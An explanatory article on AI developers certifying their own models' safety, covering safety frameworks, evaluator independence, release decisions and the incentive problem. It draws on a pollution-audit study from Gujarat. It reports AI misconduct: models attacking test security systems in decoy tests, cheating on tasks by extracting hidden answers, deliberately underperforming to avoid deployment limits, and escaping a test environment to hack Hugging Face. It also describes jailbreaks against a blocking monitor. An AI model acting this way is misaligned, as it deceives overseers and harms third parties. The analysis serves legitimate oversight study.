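# Self-certification of AI safety by AI companies: conflicts of interest in internal ethics teams, vendor-funded benchmarks and policy documents

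## What self-certification of AI safety is

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release and mostly judge the results themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured how well its model Astra could break into computer systems. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

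In the same announcement, OpenAI also assessed the protections around the model. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, and Astra resisted 91.5 percent of the company's own set of attempts to get past those refusals, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built decoy tests, in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and released the model two days later.

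Self-certification is a company's declaration, based on its own assessment, that its product meets a safety standard. The declaration can be as informal as a sentence in a blog post. The company doesn't have to write the standard itself, but frontier AI developers usually do, which makes their self-certification weaker than a manufacturer's declaration against a public body's standard. For example, OpenAI measured Astra against its own Preparedness Framework. A safety framework of this kind is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI wrote the standard, built some of the tests, ran them, decided what counted as good enough and published the outcome. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves"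 (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

Self-certified claims can be true. OpenAI published the Critical rating even though it was an unwelcome result. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its launch report on the model and its tests, OpenAI also conceded that Astra had become harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Within three weeks, it had corrected some health scores because of a misconfigured test and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A company acting purely in its own interest would probably have left some of this out. But readers have mostly OpenAI's word for both the damaging and the reassuring findings.

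### Who does the assessing

In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. In a second-party assessment, a contractor hired by the developer tests it. In a third-party assessment, the tester has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes a process centred on first-party assessment, in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the protections are adequate. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate".

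Companies also use "third party" more loosely than the definition allows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to evaluations, by outside experts the company invites, that confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. According to Stanford HAI, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI gave a more detailed list at the 2024 workshop: red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) whom the company recruits, specialist assessors such as government AI safety institutes, and outside research that the company supports. A government institute comes close to being a third party, while a recruited red-teamer looks more like a contractor. An evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement but takes no fee fits neither definition well.

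### Evaluation, benchmark, audit, attestation

People also use the terms for this work loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives sound definitions. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. "Assessment" covers both.

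A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It is narrower than an evaluation, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, treats it as one part of an evaluation, alongside the test conditions and the grading. The Astra tests show why the difference matters. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI trusted this result least because it worried about contamination, meaning that material from the test may have reached the model in training. So it built a new version from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

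An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, intended to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor can therefore examine matters that benchmarks cannot, such as who approved a release and on what evidence. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for third-party work with deep access to non-public information, and they define four levels of assurance. The best current practice is at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now.

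An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made either by the company itself or by an auditor about the company. Its value depends on the work behind the signature, and the formal rules leave much about that work open. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, distinguishes the party responsible for the thing being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the engagement and the practitioner who carries it out. But *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an explanation of the standard by the AI audit firm BABL AI, explains that the responsible party may also do the measuring and commission the engagement. An AI company could therefore measure its own model, choose a practitioner to check the result, and publish a statement that follows the standard.

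### Four questions about independence

The labels settle little, so it helps to ask what power the assessed company has over the assessor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the provider of the testing infrastructure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public sees. Any one of these four kinds of control can compromise an assessment's independence.

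1. Who pays? Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, and Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a case of a company commissioning and paying for its own evaluation.
2. Who appoints? OpenAI speaks of "inviting external experts", and a company that issues invitations can stop issuing them.
3. Who controls access? SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had the pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only from 2 to 9 April 2026.
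4. Who controls publication? METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A failure on one of these questions means that the company could have interfered, not that it did. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review its report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. METR nonetheless disclosed that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and told readers not to take the evaluation for robust formal oversight. The test has to concern the company's powers because readers cannot tell from a report alone whether it was softened.

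Partial independence is common and has some value. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets out terms for assessing AI products in medical education. The applicant pays a fee that does not depend on a favourable finding. The assessors fix their clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before seeing any output, and the applicant can correct facts but has no control over ratings. The money still comes from the interested party, but these terms remove several of the ways it could influence the result.

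Of the four, access may be the easiest to underrate. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of AI safety institutes. In one of those tests, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Across the cases, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. The study mostly concerns poorly funded evaluators, so it may exaggerate the problem for a well-equipped laboratory. But even a well-equipped laboratory cannot repeat a test on a model that the developer has withdrawn.

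### The conflict of interest

Self-certification matters because a company that certifies its own product bears the cost of a failed test and earns the revenue from a pass, while much of the harm from a wrong pass falls on other people.

The Astra release shows what a company gives up by being cautious and what it gains by releasing a model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some of its training for two weeks, and held some larger runs back for longer, after what it calls the Hugging Face incident. Releasing the model brought in money from subscribers and business customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the business prices on launch day in *GPT‑6 Astra*: $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $50 per million of output. OpenAI also used the safety result to sell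 the model. It told customers that Astra was its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best keeps to what people intend, and that they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence.

When a company misjudges the safety of its own AI, others can suffer the harm. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, and this was a failure of containment during testing rather than a bad release, but the company running the test was the one that judged it secure enough.

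A simple calculation shows how much such a split can change a decision. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after more safety work, is worth *g* to the company, and that the extra work would remove a probability *p* of an accident that does total harm *H*, of which the company bears a share *s*. The company gains from releasing now if *g* is greater than *p* × *s* × *H*. If everyone's losses count, *g* must be greater than *p* × *H*. As an invented example, let the gain be $100 million, the total harm $50 billion, and the company's share 4 percent, or $2 billion. The company then gains from releasing at any probability below 5 percent, but the limit is 0.2 percent when all losses count. A company that honestly and correctly estimates the risk at 1 percent will therefore release the model, even though the expected loss to everyone together is five times the company's gain.

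This crude model leaves out what users gain from having the product sooner, which the company does not fully capture either. Lawsuits or lost reputation could also push *s* well above 4 percent. Both effects narrow the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it.

Customers can rarely see when an AI company is careless, which makes it hard for them to punish it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models as a credence good, the economist's term for a product whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge. Buyers rely on published scores instead, and their purchases bring the developer revenue and the attention of investors. Brundage and colleagues conclude that less careful developers can spend less on safety than careful ones and still make similar claims.

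None of this requires anyone to lie. In the example above the company estimated the risk correctly, but in practice the estimate itself can drift, because safety testing is full of choices on which reasonable people differ. For example, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A team three weeks from a launch would face the same choice but would prefer a particular answer, and it could pick a defensible method that gives that answer without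 noticing its preference.

Working together makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and jointly explain warnings away. They also describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Insiders also sometimes miss problems. Before several releases, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Those cases are evidence for outside testing regardless of the companies' motives.

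### Which companies and products

Two groups of companies certify themselves this way. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count systems up to a year behind the state of the art as frontier. The second group is vendors that sell AI tools for particular work, such as research software for lawyers, diagnostic or note-taking tools for hospitals, and office assistants. Many of these vendors build on a frontier developer's model.

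A frontier developer mostly has to ask whether its model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act against instructions, while a hospital's supplier may be more concerned with whether its tool invents a symptom. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants in one product and drafts emails in another, and say that independent verification may be needed only for the screening. They argue that a finding should hold only for the version, setting and use that the assessors examined. On that view, a developer's favourable result for its model does not certify the products that other companies build on it.

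Vendors and their customers often struggle to fill this gap because they rarely have the information about the underlying model that a proper test needs. Much of the checking therefore consists of asking the seller questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Guide to Evaluating Vendors on AI Capabilities and Offerings* (2025), for example, supplies questions for medical schools to ask vendors of AI tools for choosing students and residents, along with scales for rating the answers. A vendor can answer in good faith and still be passing on a model developer's assurances that it cannot check.

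## How a developer approves its own model for release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and all three follow a broadly similar process to release a new model. The company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, its staff test the model against them, senior people advise on the release and decide whether it goes ahead, and the company publishes a system card with the product. At every step, the company makes choices that outsiders mostly cannot see.

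### Thresholds and tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if it would make an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It is Critical if it would open a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

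OpenAI also chooses what goes on the list. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, saying that the risk did not fit its criteria and that society-wide measures would deal with it better. In May 2026 it included a related category, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory.

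Anthropic has had the most trouble defining its threshold for AI that automates research. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Its stated reason, that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, is sensible. But crossing the threshold is also one of the conditions that require Anthropic to seek an outside review of its risk assessment, so narrowing the threshold also delays that review.

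Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on elicitation, meaning how hard the testers try to draw the ability out. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's launch report for a coding model, describes two cautious choices that make a high rating more likely. When judging whether the model had crossed a threshold, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. It also counted a simulated network attack as solved if one attempt in 16 worked.

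Even so, results can depend on the test method. Irregular, an outside security company, tested both GPT-5.3-Codex and the older GPT-5.2-thinking on simulated network attacks. The newer model succeeded 86 percent of the time and the older one every time, but Irregular used different scaffolding for each, which may well explain why the newer one did worse. Models can also deliberately underperform. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and that in some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding limits on its deployment.

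The company also sets the release schedule. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor meant to block dangerous hacking requests to the model. The monitor was attached to earlier models during these attacks, and OpenAI judged that the newer model could change some results but probably not by much. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of technical trouble setting up the rest. Neither shortcut looks serious, but a team with no launch date could have repeated the attacks with the monitor attached to the finished model. In its framework, OpenAI tells its internal advisers to keep their requests for further work as "non-disruptive as possible".

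### Who reads the results and who signs

The red-teamers' results left much to OpenAI's judgement. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections whatever the harmful request. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. In a second campaign, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI concluded that the jailbreaks were no reason to hold back the release and that it would fix them. It argued that they are hard to find, that it could detect and ban the people who used them, and that the monitor was only one layer of protection.

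The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built its own universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests supplied by OpenAI. This casts some doubt on the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find, although the institute's testers are much more skilled than most attackers. In its framework, OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the system card does not state how many successful jailbreaks would have stopped the launch. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the monitor met a preset standard or OpenAI judged the results good enough after seeing them.

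At OpenAI, an internal panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the panel's participation. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

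At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, which covers all the company's released models and appears every three to six months. After colleagues criticise it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide together whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the board, only after approving the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Trust must both approve it too.

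Anthropic is required to have an outside reviewer examine the report only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the published version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism that leaves out confidential details. But they receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, so the formal review can start after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

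The office that approves a release is much harder to identify at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section in its April update, but the independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when that is.

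Publication is the last step. OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release the model, but it may summarise or redact this information for reasons of safety or intellectual property. Its published account of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which the advisory group relied on.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The company was not certain that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed all three of its indicator tests, and OpenAI said it could not rule the level out.

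The rating triggered a list of obligations, which OpenAI's framework sets out in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both abilities could get around OpenAI's controls and undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

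The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had triggered the requirement and released the model without the protections. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It had legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. Even if the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

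OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. It had already stated in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

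The text alone favors the critics' reading. The safeguards column lists the requirement without the condition, which OpenAI could have added at any time since April 2025. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though, because a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed next to it.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In an appendix, OpenAI lists several claims that a company could establish to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model lacks autonomous ability. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had to establish this as part of its safety case, as the critics hold, or could rely on its own experts' judgement that the requirement never applied.

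The evidence for that judgement was weak. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark of computer tasks. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use ran after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. The card's other findings were mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and a US government tester watched the model keep making progress over tens of hours, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

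OpenAI handled doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model fell short of High autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy reliably. Assuming High cyber ability required protections that OpenAI had already prepared for launch, while assuming High autonomy would have required protections that it had not finished building. That may be a coincidence, and the experts may have been right about the model. An outside assessor with the same evidence might have reached the same conclusion, but would not have had to delay a launch of its own if it had decided otherwise.

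No enforcement action over the release has become public. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the document that meets its legal duties in California. The new framework has no equivalent of the disputed line about safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, although OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

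The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. They reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it in February, since the July models were later and more capable. But it does mean that the condition OpenAI had relied on to postpone the safeguards lasted about five months at most.

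Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical rating, which requires a model to be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Nolan reported that Johnston doubted whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough to count. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

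### Changing the framework

The companies can also change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes, and the leaders who decide on releases also decide on the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic made the most far-reaching revision. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. That promise applied whatever other developers did. In the third version, of February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it expects to carry out regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

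Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

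The reasoning is coherent, but every developer can use it at once, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic tries to limit this with promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It has made no promise to delay in the case it was worried about, where at least one close rival has weak safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

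Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's reason is that a careless competitor raises the overall risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

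These conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, especially the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and staying safer than a very careless rival isn't hard. In ordinary decisions, the advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. Anthropic is stricter, since its board and Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on such a comparison.

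*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, explains that one original aim was to set deadlines that would push companies to work urgently on safeguards. Such deadlines create less pressure if the company can rewrite its promise when they arrive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, leaves open whether the revision will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

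Some revisions have tightened the rules. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update raised the security standard for models that criminals or hostile groups could misuse, and the previous update, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced, had covered more kinds of risk. Anthropic gave its Trust the power to demand outside reviews in April 2026. But in May 2025 it had narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a stolen copy was a less likely route.

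OpenAI began its current rewrite of its safety framework when it came close to the highest threshold, Critical. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Because OpenAI sets those standards itself, it also decides when the halt ends. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it had paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

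The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI said that it was tightening its standards more widely as models improved, and that the Hugging Face breach was not the only cause of the rewrite. Two weeks later, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI had therefore made a real sacrifice by stopping some work, but it was still deciding what its top threshold should require when the first model reached it.

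### The case for self-assessment

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves, and the best is access. An unreleased model exists only inside the company, often for months, and some of its faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that staff had started to use internally. They saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, paused access, and built new tests based on what they learned. An outside assessor who came in just before launch could not have done that.

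Expertise is a related reason. One of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement uses 20 problems that had each held up a major internal project for at least a day, along with the original code and logs, so only people inside the company could have written it. Staff who read the transcripts of simulated attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had twice solved a task by an unintended route, using passwords and keys that a logging system had exposed. An outsider who saw only the scores would have counted these as ordinary successes. The staff fixed the flaws and reran the tests.

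A developer can also act quickly on a problem, before a regulator or anyone else knows about it. OpenAI held up work on Astra weeks before the model's release. It also accepted a computing overhead of about 20 percent for new monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there".

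Secrecy is also a real constraint. A full account of a model's safeguards would help people trying to defeat them, and much of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear risks is classified. Anthropic restricts some of its most sensitive risk information even among its own staff. It had earlier promised to show the complete Risk Report to everyone with regular clearance, but now promises to show it to at least 200 employees.

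But a company can reduce the obstacles of access and secrecy when it wants to. OpenAI gave British and American government testers early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. It also gave the British institute a version with the blocking monitor attached, which allowed the institute to find its jailbreak in 10 hours. Anthropic's plan for outside review lets reviewers see almost everything if they keep it confidential. These examples suggest that a developer's staff have to do a large share of the testing, but they do little to show that the company's executives should also decide whether the results are good enough.

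The remaining argument is that a company caught making false claims would damage its reputation. This pressure exists. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from Pennsylvania's Attorney General, records that 15 US states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. But the pressure works only on what outsiders can detect. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its admission that the wording was ambiguous. A company that wrote vaguer commitments and disclosed less would have given the group much less to complain about.

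Anthropic does not defend self-assessment as a permanent arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to govern developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It adds that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for this kind of outside review.

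## What a favourable result from an interested party is worth

A company's report that its own model passed a safety test is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how reliably the tester catches unsafe models. As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 products are safe and that all 900 pass the test. If the tester catches 80 of the 100 unsafe products, the other 20 also pass, and a product that passes has a 97.8 percent chance of being safe (900 in 920). If the tester catches only 20 of them, the other 80 pass, and the chance falls to 91.8 percent (900 in 980).

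A buyer who knew only that 90 percent of such products are safe would have been 90 percent confident before seeing any test. A pass from the strict tester removes nearly four-fifths of the buyer's doubt, while a pass from the lax tester removes less than a fifth.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of a pass if the product is safe divided by the chance of a pass if it is unsafe. The ratio is 100/20, or 5, for the strict tester and 100/80, or 1.25, for the lax one. Multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, so odds of 9 to 1 become 45 to 1 with the strict tester and 11.25 to 1 with the lax one. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

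| Unsafe products caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passed product is safe, if 90% are safe | The same, if 50% are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 91.8% | 55.6% |
| 0% | 1 | 90% | 50% |

A conflict of interest lowers the share of unsafe products that a tester catches, but rarely to zero, so a pass from an interested party is weak evidence but not worthless. Readers seldom know that share. Someone who thinks a tester is equally likely to be strict or lax should assume that half of all unsafe products get through, which makes the likelihood ratio 2 and the chance of safety 94.7 percent. The estimate is the same even if the tester was in fact strict. Careful companies therefore lose credit because outsiders can't tell them from careless ones.

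An unfavourable result can be stronger evidence when it comes from an interested party. Suppose, more realistically, that testers sometimes fail a safe product by mistake. A strict tester fails 5 percent of safe products and 80 percent of unsafe ones, so a fail is 16 times as likely for an unsafe product. A lax tester, which gives its own product the benefit of every doubt, fails 0.5 percent of safe products and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so a fail is 40 times as likely for an unsafe product. If the product starts with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, a fail from the strict tester raises that chance to 64 percent, and a fail from the lax tester raises it to 82 percent. For this reason, OpenAI's concession that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is strong evidence. An admission is against interest only if it harms the company, and the Critical rating for hacking is a less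 clear case because it also advertises a very capable model.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

One way to find out how much a tester misses is to have someone else repeat the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, and the researchers inferred that many auditors were not taking all the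 readings.

The two-year experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones: the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it.

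Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. For particulates (fine airborne dust), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but 59 percent actually did. Auditors placed 73 percent of their particulate readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that held only 19 percent of the repeated readings. A plant that barely complies presumably attracts less attention than one that complies by a wide margin.

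The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

These results suggest that auditors caught roughly 35 percent of violations under the old rules, when 44.3 percent of repeated readings were over the limit and auditors reported 15.5 percent. Under the new rules the figures were 38.5 and 33.1 percent, so they caught about 86 percent. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a compliant reading as for a violation under the old rules, and about 7 times as likely under the new ones. A regulator who received a passing reading under the old rules could therefore be only 66 percent confident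 that it was true, compared with 56 percent without the audit.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator punished large violations much more severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

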